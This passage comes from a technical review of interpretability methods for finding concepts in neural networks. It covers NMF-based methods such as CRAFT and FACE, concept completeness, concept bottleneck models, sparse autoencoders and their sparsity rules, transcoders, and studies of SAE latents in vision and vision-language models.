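Late layers tend to merge concepts that are separate in earlier layers, so a concept found in a late layer can look like a mixture of several. CRAFT therefore works recursively. It takes the 10% of crops in which a concept is strongest, computes their activations at an earlier layer, and applies NMF again to those activations alone. This splits the concept into sub-concepts, and a researcher can repeat the process on any that remain unclear.

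The evidence that sub-concepts are clearer is modest. In an odd-one-out test with five crops, laypeople's accuracy rose from 61% for concepts to 67% for sub-concepts, while experts' rise from 70% to 75% was not statistically significant. Both groups also judged that a crop fitted its sub-concept better than the parent concept about three times out of four. But a crop will usually look more like a narrower set of images it belongs to, whether or not the network treats that set as a unit.

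CRAFT's other main step ranks the concepts by how much the output varies when the amount of each concept varies. The method multiplies each coefficient in $U$ by a random number between 0, which removes the concept, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. It then rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. After many repetitions with different random numbers $M_1, \dots, M_r$, the total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

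$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random numbers except $M_i$. The numerator holds the other concepts fixed, measures how much the output varies with concept $i$ alone, and averages this over many settings of the others.

If the output is $2M_1 + M_2$, the two indices are 0.8 and 0.2. If it is $M_1M_2$, so that each concept affects the output only in combination with the other, both indices are 4/7. They add up to more than 1 because both include the shared effect. TCAV uses only the slope for a tiny step, which is noisier in layers far from the output. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class logit fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with TCAV's.

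They also tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's answers on new images. A score of 1 means people did as well as others who saw no explanations. With huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, compared with 1.15 for ACE and 1.34 for the best method that only highlights important pixels. With leaves, a harder task for non-experts, CRAFT was barely ahead of the best highlighting method (1.15 against 1.13). With two species of fox, it scored 0.87, so people did worse with the concepts than without them, and none of the other methods helped either.

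### How classes still shape the result

ACE and CRAFT usually analyse one class at a time, so they can pick up differences within the class that class means average away. In the earlier example of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, k-means with two groups would split the cat photographs into left-facing and right-facing ones.

Two other features of these methods make pose hard to find. Both methods divide photographs into pieces, and a patch of fur doesn't show which way the cat faces. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE covers only concepts that appear as groups of pixels, and that more abstract ones may be difficult to extract automatically. Both methods also rank concepts by their effect on the class, so if pose doesn't change the "cat" logit, it will rank last. Ranking this way is reasonable for explaining why the network classified an image as a cat, but not for finding what else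 the network represents.

Analysing classes separately also hides the concepts they share. Grass behind rabbits and grass behind squirrels would produce two separate vectors, and someone would have to compare them to notice that both represent grass.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, tie concepts even more closely to the class decision, because NMF minimises the error in the activations, and even a small error there can change the output a lot. If a neuron has a weight of 50 in a class logit, an error of 0.1 in that neuron changes the logit by 5. Bhusal and colleagues took photographs that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. Accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%.

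FACE therefore adds a second term to the quantity that NMF minimises:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A-UV\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the class probabilities that the network gives for the original and the rebuilt activations. The KL divergence measures how much they differ and is zero when they are identical. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to this difference.

With this change, the network kept its 100% accuracy on all the classes in that comparison. Bhusal and colleagues also measured how quickly accuracy falls as they remove the most important concepts, on a scale where higher is better. On ImageNet, FACE scored 0.89, CRAFT 0.75 and ICE, an earlier NMF method, 0.48. Some of this advantage is due to FACE's design, because it optimises agreement with the classifier and the test measures the classifier's accuracy. FACE's improvement over CRAFT in KL divergence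 was small for the ResNet-34 on ImageNet (0.220 against 0.240) and much larger for MobileNetV2 (0.221 against 0.400).

The new term can change which concepts appear. In a hair-colour classifier, CRAFT's top concept for "grey hair" was the hair, while FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on faces, which is plausible if older people have both grey hair and wrinkles, but they ran no user study. They also describe FACE as class-specific, and the new term doesn't help it find a concept such as pose if that concept leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

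### Learning one set of concepts for all classes

In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) learned a single set of concept vectors for all classes. They worried that a list of important concepts might still leave most of a network's decisions unexplained, so they defined a measure of how sufficient the concepts are for explaining them.

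To compute it, they score each part of an input by its dot product with each concept vector and set low scores to zero. A small additional network tries to rebuild the layer's activation from these scores alone, and the rest of the original network classifies the result. Completeness is the accuracy achieved in this way, compared with the accuracy of the original network:

$$\eta = \frac{a_{\text{concepts}} - a_{\text{guess}}}{a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{guess}}}$$

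For example, random guessing among 50 classes is right 2% of the time. If the original network reaches 90% accuracy and the concept scores alone allow 80%, completeness is (0.80 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.89. Completeness can be zero even when a set is missing only one concept. Suppose each concept is present half the time, and the correct answer depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. Without the missing concept, the others predict the answer no better than random guessing.

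A second measure, ConceptSHAP, divides the completeness of a set among its members. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. For concept $i$ in a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, it is

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\left[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\right]$$

This amounts to adding the concepts one at a time in every order, and averaging how much completeness rises when concept $i$ is added. Suppose concept 1 alone has a completeness of 0.6, concept 2 alone 0.2, and both together 0.7. Concept 1 adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is 0.55. Concept 2 adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its share is 0.15. The two shares sum to 0.7, the completeness of both concepts together.

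Yeh and colleagues trained concept vectors to maximise completeness while keeping each vector close to its most similar image patches and different from the other vectors. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, they learned 70 vectors and removed near-duplicates, which left 53. One concept, whose closest patches show grass, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another, an oval head with large round eyes, was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. A more rectangular head was important for bobcats, lions, leopards and tigers, but also for antelopes and gorillas, a group that matches no ordinary superclass.

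The method still depends on the classes after pooling them, because its training objective uses the class labels. On film reviews that a network classifies as positive or negative, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Two grouped negative phrases and two grouped positive ones. The two negative concepts separate outright condemnation ("worst", "awful") from milder complaints that often use "not" and "even", so they are finer than the labels but still follow them.

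Yeh and colleagues' method got its best test result on images the team made, which contained up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Users looked at the image patches closest to each concept vector and recognised all five shapes with this method, compared with an average of 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with ACE. Finding one of the other ten shapes counted as a miss.

*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) searches for concepts without class labels. It starts from the observation that an image patch can show a car, a plane or the sky, but rarely more than one of these. If there were a detector for every such concept, only a few would respond to any patch. The method reverses this reasoning by searching for a set of directions, each with its own threshold, of which only a few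 respond at each position in the image.

Doumanoglou and colleagues report that these directions are easier to interpret than the original neurons across several networks and training datasets. However, the search does not favour concepts that affect the network's decision. The method also requires the directions to be at right angles to each other, so it can find at most one concept per neuron, which is too few if the superposition hypothesis is right.

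### Building classifiers from discovered concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores a list of concepts and then predicts the class from those scores. Usually, people or a language model supply the list. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) instead find the concepts by applying NMF to the activations of an existing network's last hidden layer. Their unsupervised concept bottleneck model (UCBM) measures the cosine similarity between an activation and each concept vector, then passes only the highest similarities to a linear classifier trained on the class labels.

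On ImageNet, the UCBM used an average of 42 of its 3,000 available concepts per photograph. Its accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 80.9% for the original network. Label-free CBM, which starts from a list written by a language model, reached 78.1% while using about 4,200 concepts per photograph. A UCBM can therefore give much shorter explanations with little loss of accuracy. But on birds and scenes, VLG-CBM, another model with a predefined list, was about half a percentage point more accurate than the UCBM.

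High accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Schrodi and colleagues replaced the discovered vectors with random ones and found that the classifier still did well if it could use many of them at once. This problem is called information leakage, and it arises because enough arbitrary measurements of an activation contain most of its information, including the class. When the classifier could use only a few concepts per photograph, accuracy fell sharply for the random vectors but stayed high for the discovered ones, so limiting the number of active concepts helps. Leakage could also affect completeness, which also measures only whether a classifier can recover the answer.

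In a more direct check, editing the blade out of a photograph of a chainsaw lowered the image's similarity to the "saw blade" concept from about 0.5 to 0.25, which is evidence that the concept's vector responds to the blade. The similarity didn't fall to zero, so the vector probably also represents other things that tend to appear with a saw blade.

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM), which trains a concept layer on top of an existing image network instead of extracting concepts afterwards. For each concept, the layer computes a vector and compares it with a learned prototype to get the probability that the concept is present. The model is trained to rebuild each photograph from its concepts, predict the photograph's class, and keep each concept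 active in a chosen share of the photographs, such as one in five.

Training LCBM to reconstruct the photograph pushes it to keep properties such as pose and colour, even if they don't help to predict the class. On CIFAR-100, its reconstruction error was 0.55, compared with 0.74 and 0.82 for two earlier models that learn their own concepts. LCBM was also the most accurate of the interpretable models compared. De Santis and colleagues report an accuracy gain of up to 17% over the next best model on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, with only 30 concepts. They also report that participants in a user study found LCBM's concepts more intuitive.

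These results don't show that 30 nameable properties are enough to identify 200 classes. In principle, eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 classes, even if none of the questions means anything to a person. LCBM also uses more than yes-or-no answers. Each concept has a vector, which for "vehicle" can include colour and size, and which determines how much the concept counts towards each class. For CIFAR-100, there were 20 concepts, as many as there are superclasses, and De Santis and colleagues call them "macro-class concepts". A layer of that size may well learn groups of classes.

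### Weaknesses and proposed remedies

Francesco Locatello and others showed in 2019 that data alone are not enough to identify meaningful components, so a method needs a further assumption to prefer one set of components over another. Yeh and colleagues cite this result, as do Bhusal and colleagues, and both teams favour concepts that preserve the classifier's predictions, which makes the concepts depend on the classes again. Requiring values to be non-negative, as NMF does, or assuming that each patch contains only a few concepts avoids this dependence, but a network need not satisfy either assumption.

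Users also have to choose how many concepts to look for. Bhusal and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 per class and found little improvement beyond 25, while Schrodi and colleagues found that a UCBM's accuracy kept rising as they added concepts. Neither result shows how many concepts the network represents. CRAFT's recursion makes the initial choice less important because a researcher can split a concept later, but they still have to judge when a concept is clear enough to stop splitting.

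The choice of layer also affects which concepts are found. The UCBM takes its concepts only from the last hidden layer, where the pressure to separate the classes is strongest. Schrodi and colleagues suggest adding concepts from earlier layers, which might represent windows and wheels before a later layer combines them into a car.

Finally, a discovered vector has no name. Schrodi and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to describe the concepts in their UCBM. Most descriptions were good, but many were poor, especially for more abstract concepts and those not centred on an object. The team had to correct the poor descriptions or write new ones by hand. Automatic naming therefore works worst for the concepts least like classes, and a researcher who discards every concept without a clear name will be left mostly with objects.

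## How do sparse autoencoders find concepts without any classes?

ACE and CRAFT usually find a few dozen concepts in the activations of one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find thousands or millions at once, in activations from any mixture of inputs, and it trains without class labels. It is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of dictionary vectors, with only a few weights above zero. Researchers who use SAEs hope that the vectors that make these sparse sums possible will also represent concepts.

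### From an activation to a code and back

Let $z$ be an activation with one number per neuron, and let the SAE have $m$ latents. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns $z$ into a code $f$, a list of $m$ numbers that are zero or positive:

$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(z - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The second half, the decoder, turns the code back into an approximation of the activation:

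$$\hat{z} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder first subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$, a learned vector that serves as a baseline activation. It then takes the dot product of the result with each latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds that latent's offset from $b_{\text{enc}}$. This gives one number per latent, called the pre-activation. The non-linearity $\sigma$ then sets negative or small pre-activations to zero. In the simplest SAEs, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The decoder multiplies each latent's dictionary vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by the latent's value in the code and adds the results.

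Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small over many activations, often billions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z - \hat{z}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is a sparsity penalty that grows as the code uses more latents. Neither term uses class labels. After training, a researcher looks at the inputs that give a latent its highest values and tries to work out what they share.

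This is the factorisation $A \approx UV$ again, with the codes as the rows of $U$ and the dictionary vectors as the rows of $V$. However, an SAE can have many more dictionary vectors than the layer has neurons, as the superposition hypothesis requires.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

The earlier example of superposition, with three concepts and two neurons, also shows what an SAE can recover. Take three dictionary vectors of length one, 120 degrees apart:

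$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of its input with each of the same three vectors, adds no offsets, and applies ReLU. For the activation $2d_2$, the dot products are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the code is (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns $2d_2$ exactly.

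If the first two concepts both occur at strength 1, the activation is $d_1 + d_2$, and its dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The code is then (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0), and the rebuilt activation is half as long as the original. Doubling the encoder's output would correct this case but make the previous one wrong. If all three concepts occur at strength 1, their vectors cancel out, the activation is (0, 0), and no encoder can recover the concepts from it.

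Such errors are rarer when the concepts are sparser. If each of the three concepts is present independently in half of all inputs, then 57% of the inputs with any concept have at least two, and the code is wrong for all of those. If each is present in only 1% of inputs, the share with at least two falls to 1% of the inputs with any concept.

The error with two concepts comes from the encoder, not the dictionary, because the code (1, 1, 0) would rebuild that activation perfectly. This code also has the smallest sum of all the non-negative codes that do so. Classical sparse coding searches for such a code separately for each input. An SAE's encoder instead makes a single pass, which is much faster but can give the wrong code even with the right dictionary.

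### Four ways to keep the code short

The most direct penalty would count the active latents, a number known as L0. But the count changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Early SAEs for language models therefore penalised the sum of the code, its L1 norm. The side effect is shrinkage. Suppose an activation contains one concept at strength $a$, and the matching dictionary vector has length one. Training minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at

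$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a strength of 3 becomes 2.8, and any strength below 0.2 becomes 0. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in trained SAEs. They kept the choice of active latents fixed and searched for the values that best rebuilt each activation. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, these values tended to be higher than the encoder's values.

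Their own SAEs replace the penalty with TopK, a rule from earlier work by Makhzani and Frey that keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each input and sets the others to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets L0 directly. The drawback is that every input gets the same number of latents, regardless of how much it contains.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this rule by keeping the $B \times k$ largest pre-activations across a training batch of $B$ inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. In their tests, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they replace the rule with a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest values kept during training, so that an input's code doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

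JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaving values above it unchanged and setting values below it to zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train such SAEs by penalizing L0 directly. In the one-concept case, dropping a value of $a$ adds $a^2$ to the error and reduces the penalty by $\lambda$, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the threshold is about 0.63, so a strength of 3 remains 3.

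A slight change in a threshold usually has no effect on the loss for any single activation. But averaged over many activations, the loss does change, because a few pre-activations lie close enough to the threshold to cross it. For latent $i$ with threshold $\theta_i$, the slope of the average loss is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \left(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i)$$

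Here $\pi_i$ is the pre-activation, $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common pre-activations at the threshold are, and $I_i$ is the increase in reconstruction error from losing the latent at the threshold. Training raises the threshold when that increase is below $\lambda$ and lowers it when the increase is above $\lambda$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from the pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold.

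The table applies the four rules to the same pre-activations for two inputs and four latents, with $k = 2$ and JumpReLU thresholds of 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.05.

| Rule | Input A: 3.0, 2.0, 1.2, 0.1 | Input B: 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (L1 penalty in training) | 3.0, 2.0, 1.2, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0 |
| TopK | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 3.0, 2.0, 1.2, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
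| JumpReLU | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0.1 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |

Each team found its own rule competitive or better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, and found that JumpReLU rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK at the same L0. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK rebuilt activations better than JumpReLU at every setting, but only at $k = 16$ did it also disturb the model's predictions less.

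These comparisons are weak evidence of whether the latents stand for concepts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also checked this with human and automated ratings, and found randomly chosen JumpReLU and TopK latents similarly interpretable. Bussmann and colleagues measured only reconstruction and prediction.

### Dictionary size, dead latents and unexplained error

The researcher also chooses the dictionary size $m$, often as a multiple of the number of neurons (the expansion factor), and this choice can affect which concepts the SAE finds. In the earlier example of cats, dogs, cars and trucks that face left or right, the class means missed pose completely. An SAE with eight latents could represent animal, vehicle, cat, dog, car, truck, facing left and facing right. A cat facing left, (2, 1, 0, 3), would be 2 of "animal", 1 of "cat" and 3 of "facing left", so pose would have its own latents without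 any pose labels.

But eight latents are also enough to give each combination, such as "cat facing left", its own latent. This second dictionary reconstructs every activation just as well, with one active latent instead of three. With unit-length dictionary vectors, its L1 norm is also lower, at about 3.7 compared with 6. Sparsity therefore favours the dictionary that never isolates pose. Real data have too many combinations for this to work everywhere, since ten independent two-way properties have only 20 values but 1,024 combinations. An SAE with a few hundred latents would have to represent at least some of those properties separately, though a larger one could represent more of the combinations.

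Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely large dictionary with $k = 1$ reconstructs every activation perfectly by having a vector for each one, but reveals no structure. Good reconstruction is therefore not a goal in itself.

Many latents in large dictionaries also tend to go unused. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in ten million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their experiments died. They also cite an SAE from Anthropic with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. To keep latents alive, they start each encoder row as a copy of the latent's dictionary vector and add a second loss term that trains dead latents to rebuild what the active ones miss. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, only 7% were dead.

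The unexplained error is the difference between an activation and its reconstruction. Researchers often report $R^2$, the share of the variance that the reconstruction captures. They also run the model on the reconstructions and measure how much worse it predicts text. Compared with setting the activations to zero, the reconstructions from GPT-4's SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But GPT-4 running on them predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The second comparison is more informative, because setting a layer to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it.

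Any concept that exists only in the unexplained part has no latent. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but when Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the trend, the fit was much better if they included some error that never disappears. That remaining error may be noise, or it may be structure that a short sum of vectors can't represent.

### From sparse coding to public collections

SAEs have a long history outside language models. Gao and colleagues credit Mallat and Zhang with introducing sparse coding with an oversized dictionary in 1993, and Bruno Olshausen and David Field with proposing in 1996 to learn the dictionary from data. In 1997, Olshausen and Field asked whether V1, the first visual area of the cortex, uses such a code. Later researchers built sparsity into autoencoders. SAEs for language models gained wide attention in 2023 through two papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly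 Interpretable Features in Language Models* by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, and *Towards Monosemanticity* by an Anthropic team. By 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs with millions of latents on their own large models.

Researchers often no longer need to train their own SAEs. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for inspecting models, hosts Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, Alibaba's Qwen Scope, and SAEs from individual researchers for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Its search covers more than 50 million latents and other vectors. The training recipes have changed less than the models. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still trains with BatchTopK and then switches to a fixed threshold.

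SAEs also have more competition and more critics than they did in 2024. Neuronpedia features newer methods most prominently, including one that translates activations into text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) critically surveys whether SAEs recover the right concepts, whether people can interpret them, and whether they are useful. Goodfire's work on neurons raises a more basic doubt, because there is less need for a learned dictionary if most neurons already have one main meaning.

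A related tool, the transcoder, learns to predict the output $z_{\text{out}}$ of a block of neurons from the activation $z_{\text{in}}$ that enters it, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation it receives. The prediction passes through a wide, sparse layer, and the reconstruction loss is $\lVert z_{\text{out}} - W_{\text{dec}}f(z_{\text{in}}) - b_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2$. An SAE's latents show what is present at one point in a network, but not how the next block uses it. A transcoder can replace the block, so researchers can trace how latents in one layer contribute to latents in the next. The direct contribution is the earlier latent's value multiplied by a fixed weight, which is the dot product of the earlier latent's dictionary vector and the later latent's encoder row. Gemma Scope 2 includes both transcoders and SAEs. Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose argued in 2025 that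 transcoders are more interpretable than SAEs.

### Curves that no neuron detected

InceptionV1, the classifier with the cat and car neuron, was a good test of SAEs on images. Cammarata, Olah and others had found a family of neurons in it that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, but some orientations had no neuron. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used an SAE to look for detectors for those orientations in one branch of a layer called mixed3b, where the known curve detectors are concentrated. The SAE used an L1 penalty, had eight latents for every neuron in the branch, and was trained on 5 billion activations from ImageNet photographs.

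Gorton then showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii, and compared how strongly each latent responded. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations between those the known neurons detect. None of these concepts could have come from a list of classes, and studying neurons one at a time had missed some of them. Gorton presents the work as a very early report that relies on examples, and doesn't say how many new detectors were found.

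It is less clear that the network treats these curves as separate concepts. Orientation is continuous, and a curve oriented halfway between two detectors' preferred orientations may partly activate both. An SAE with spare latents could assign one to that mixture, and an SAE with a larger dictionary could divide the orientations more finely. Gorton did not test whether later neurons use the new directions. Cammarata applies this kind of test when he disputes superposition in the same network, so Gorton's study doesn't settle that argument.

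Gorton also examined a "double curve" neuron that responds to two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. When Gorton trained more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties, the double latent weakened and the two single ones strengthened. This trend is expected if the neuron merely mixes two concepts, but it is not conclusive, because a strong sparsity penalty can also split a real concept into its special cases.

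Curve detectors also appear in vision transformers, a newer type of image network that divides each picture into patches. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on every layer of three such networks. One, which they call ViT, had learned to classify images. The others were CLIP and DINOv2, a model that learned from images without labels. For each layer, they chose an SAE that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained and annotated 200 latents by hand, about 6,600 in total.

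In ViT's second layer, the curve latents together covered every angle. Other latents responded to a particular row, column or patch of the image, regardless of what it showed. One latent in a deeper layer responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. In blind ratings, both the research team and 16 non-experts judged latents more interpretable than neurons in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with latents for things like a vanishing point or the narrow space between two objects.

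The team also tested whether the latents help explain ViT's decisions. They picked the latents most important to a prediction, along with the connections between them, and measured how much of the network's behaviour this small circuit reproduced. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, latents reproduced 94% of the behaviour and neurons chosen in the same way reproduced 61%.

### Latents in models of images and text

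Nobody can inspect every latent in a large SAE by hand, so Pach and colleagues proposed an automatic measure, the MonoSemanticity score (MS), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). They applied it to a large version of CLIP, whose layers have 1,024 neurons (768 after the final step). Their SAEs had between one and 64 latents per neuron, so the largest had 65,536. Most of the SAEs used about 20 latents per image.

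The score measures whether the images that activate a latent look alike. DINOv2 supplies the similarity $s_{nm}$ of each pair of images. The score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the latent's activation for image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a latent activates for only two images, its score is the similarity of those two images.

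The best original neuron scored 0.01 in every layer, while the best latent in the largest SAEs scored 1.00. But this compares one neuron with one latent chosen from tens of thousands. On average, neurons scored about 0.01 and latents between 0.03 and 0.23. The gap also depends on the model used to compare the images. With a smaller CLIP model in place of DINOv2, neurons averaged 0.48 and latents between 0.52 and 0.63.

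The measure also favours sparsity almost by design. An ordinary neuron has some activation for nearly every image, so its score will be close to the average similarity of any two images in the dataset, whatever it responds to most strongly. This probably explains why the neurons' scores were almost identical. A latent that responds only to two near-duplicate photographs would score close to 1, although it might not represent anything useful. Within SAEs, too, sparsity raised the score but worsened reconstruction. With one active latent per image, the average score was 0.37 and the $R^2$ was 31%, while with 50 they were 0.07 and 75%.

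To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed 71 people 1,000 pairs of image sets and asked which set's images looked more alike and focused on one thing. People agreed with the score 79% of the time overall, but only 56% of the time when the two sets had close scores. So the score captures visible similarity fairly well. But a latent can have one clear meaning even if its images don't look alike. For example, a latent for the V shape in InceptionV1 would probably score poorly. The highest-scoring examples that Pach and colleagues show are for koalas and hockey, which a list of classes could easily include.

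Changing a latent gives more direct evidence of what it does. LLaVA answers questions about pictures by passing CLIP's activations to a language model. Pach and colleagues gave it a blank white image, asked for a short love poem, and raised the value of a latent for pencils. As the value increased, the poem began to mention a pencil's properties, and eventually it was only about pencils. They repeated the test with 1,000 latents, this time asking for a one-word description of the white image. On average, raising the latent's value increased the similarity between the answer and the latent's top images from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283.

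In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) looked for latents that represent the same concept in both pictures and text. They studied the first 5,000 of 131,072 latents in an SAE for a later LLaVA model, with 256 latents active at a time. A larger model described what each latent's top images had in common, and did the same for its top texts. This produced 2,291 textual concepts, 470 visual ones and 132 that were both.

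The last figure depends heavily on how similar the two descriptions have to be. It fell to 23 with a stricter threshold and rose to 223 with a looser one. Even with automatic help, more than 2,000 of the latents, a large part of this dictionary, have no description.

### Concepts that several models share

If networks with different training represent the same concept, it is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, built this idea into the training of a single SAE for three models. They used DINOv2, a ViT that classifies ImageNet photographs, and SigLIP, which learned to match images with text. Each model has its own encoder and dictionary vectors, but all three share the same 6,144 latents. At each training step, one randomly chosen model $i$ supplies the code, which then has to rebuild the activations of every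 model $j$:

$$f = \text{TopK}\left(W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}(z^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\right), \qquad \hat{z}^{(j)} = W^{(j)}_{\text{dec}}f$$

Each model's code reconstructed that model's own final-layer activations with an $R^2$ of 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for ViT. When the code was used to reconstruct another model's activations, the $R^2$ was between 0.25 and 0.45. The shared code therefore carries information from one model to another, but it leaves out much of each model's activity.

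The shared concepts include the color yellow, thin wiry objects, bolts, the open jaws of animals, and the faces of animals in a group. Most of these span several ImageNet classes. The SAE was trained without labels, but the concepts it could find were limited because ImageNet's creators had collected the photographs to illustrate 1,000 classes.

To measure how widely the models share a concept, Thasarathan and colleagues compared how often it activates in each of them. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of all the activations, their measure is

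$$\text{FE} = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i$$

The score is 1 if a concept activates equally often in all three models, about 0.63 if it activates equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it activates in only one. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts scored at or near 1, and a second group clustered around 0.6. Activating equally often doesn't mean activating for the same images, so the team also measured how often concepts activated in all three models at once. For the roughly 100 concepts that contributed most to the reconstructions, 50–80% of the activations in one model occurred in all three at once.

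Concepts that often activated in all three models also tended to contribute more to the reconstructions. The correlation was 0.63 for all concepts and 0.89 for those with over 1,000 joint activations. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. But part of this correlation is built in, because a concept's contribution depends on its average activation, which rises if the concept activates more often.

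Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each model alone, counting two dictionary vectors as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the shared concepts, 38% had a match in the ViT SAE, 26% in the DINOv2 SAE and 23% in the SigLIP SAE. They suggest that training on several models reveals concepts that separate training misses. But SAEs can also differ from one training run to the next, which could explain some of the missing matches.

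Some of the concepts furthest from ImageNet's classes activated only in DINOv2. They include lines that converge towards a vanishing point, scenes viewed at an angle from the left or right, and the top faces of box-like objects. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute them to DINOv2's training, which encourages it to treat different crops and views of an image consistently. Training ViT to name the object in a picture does less to encourage it to represent the angle of view. ViT may still represent the angle in a form that this SAE missed, since the SAE's training favoured concepts that help to reconstruct the activations of all three models.

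## Do these methods find more abstract concepts, or only more detailed ones?

A dictionary with thousands of latents can contain concepts broader than class labels, such as "animal", or narrower ones, such as "giraffe behind a fence". In practice, larger dictionaries mostly add narrower concepts, partly because the training objective rewards an SAE for leaving out a general concept wherever a specific one also applies.

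### How sparsity works against general concepts

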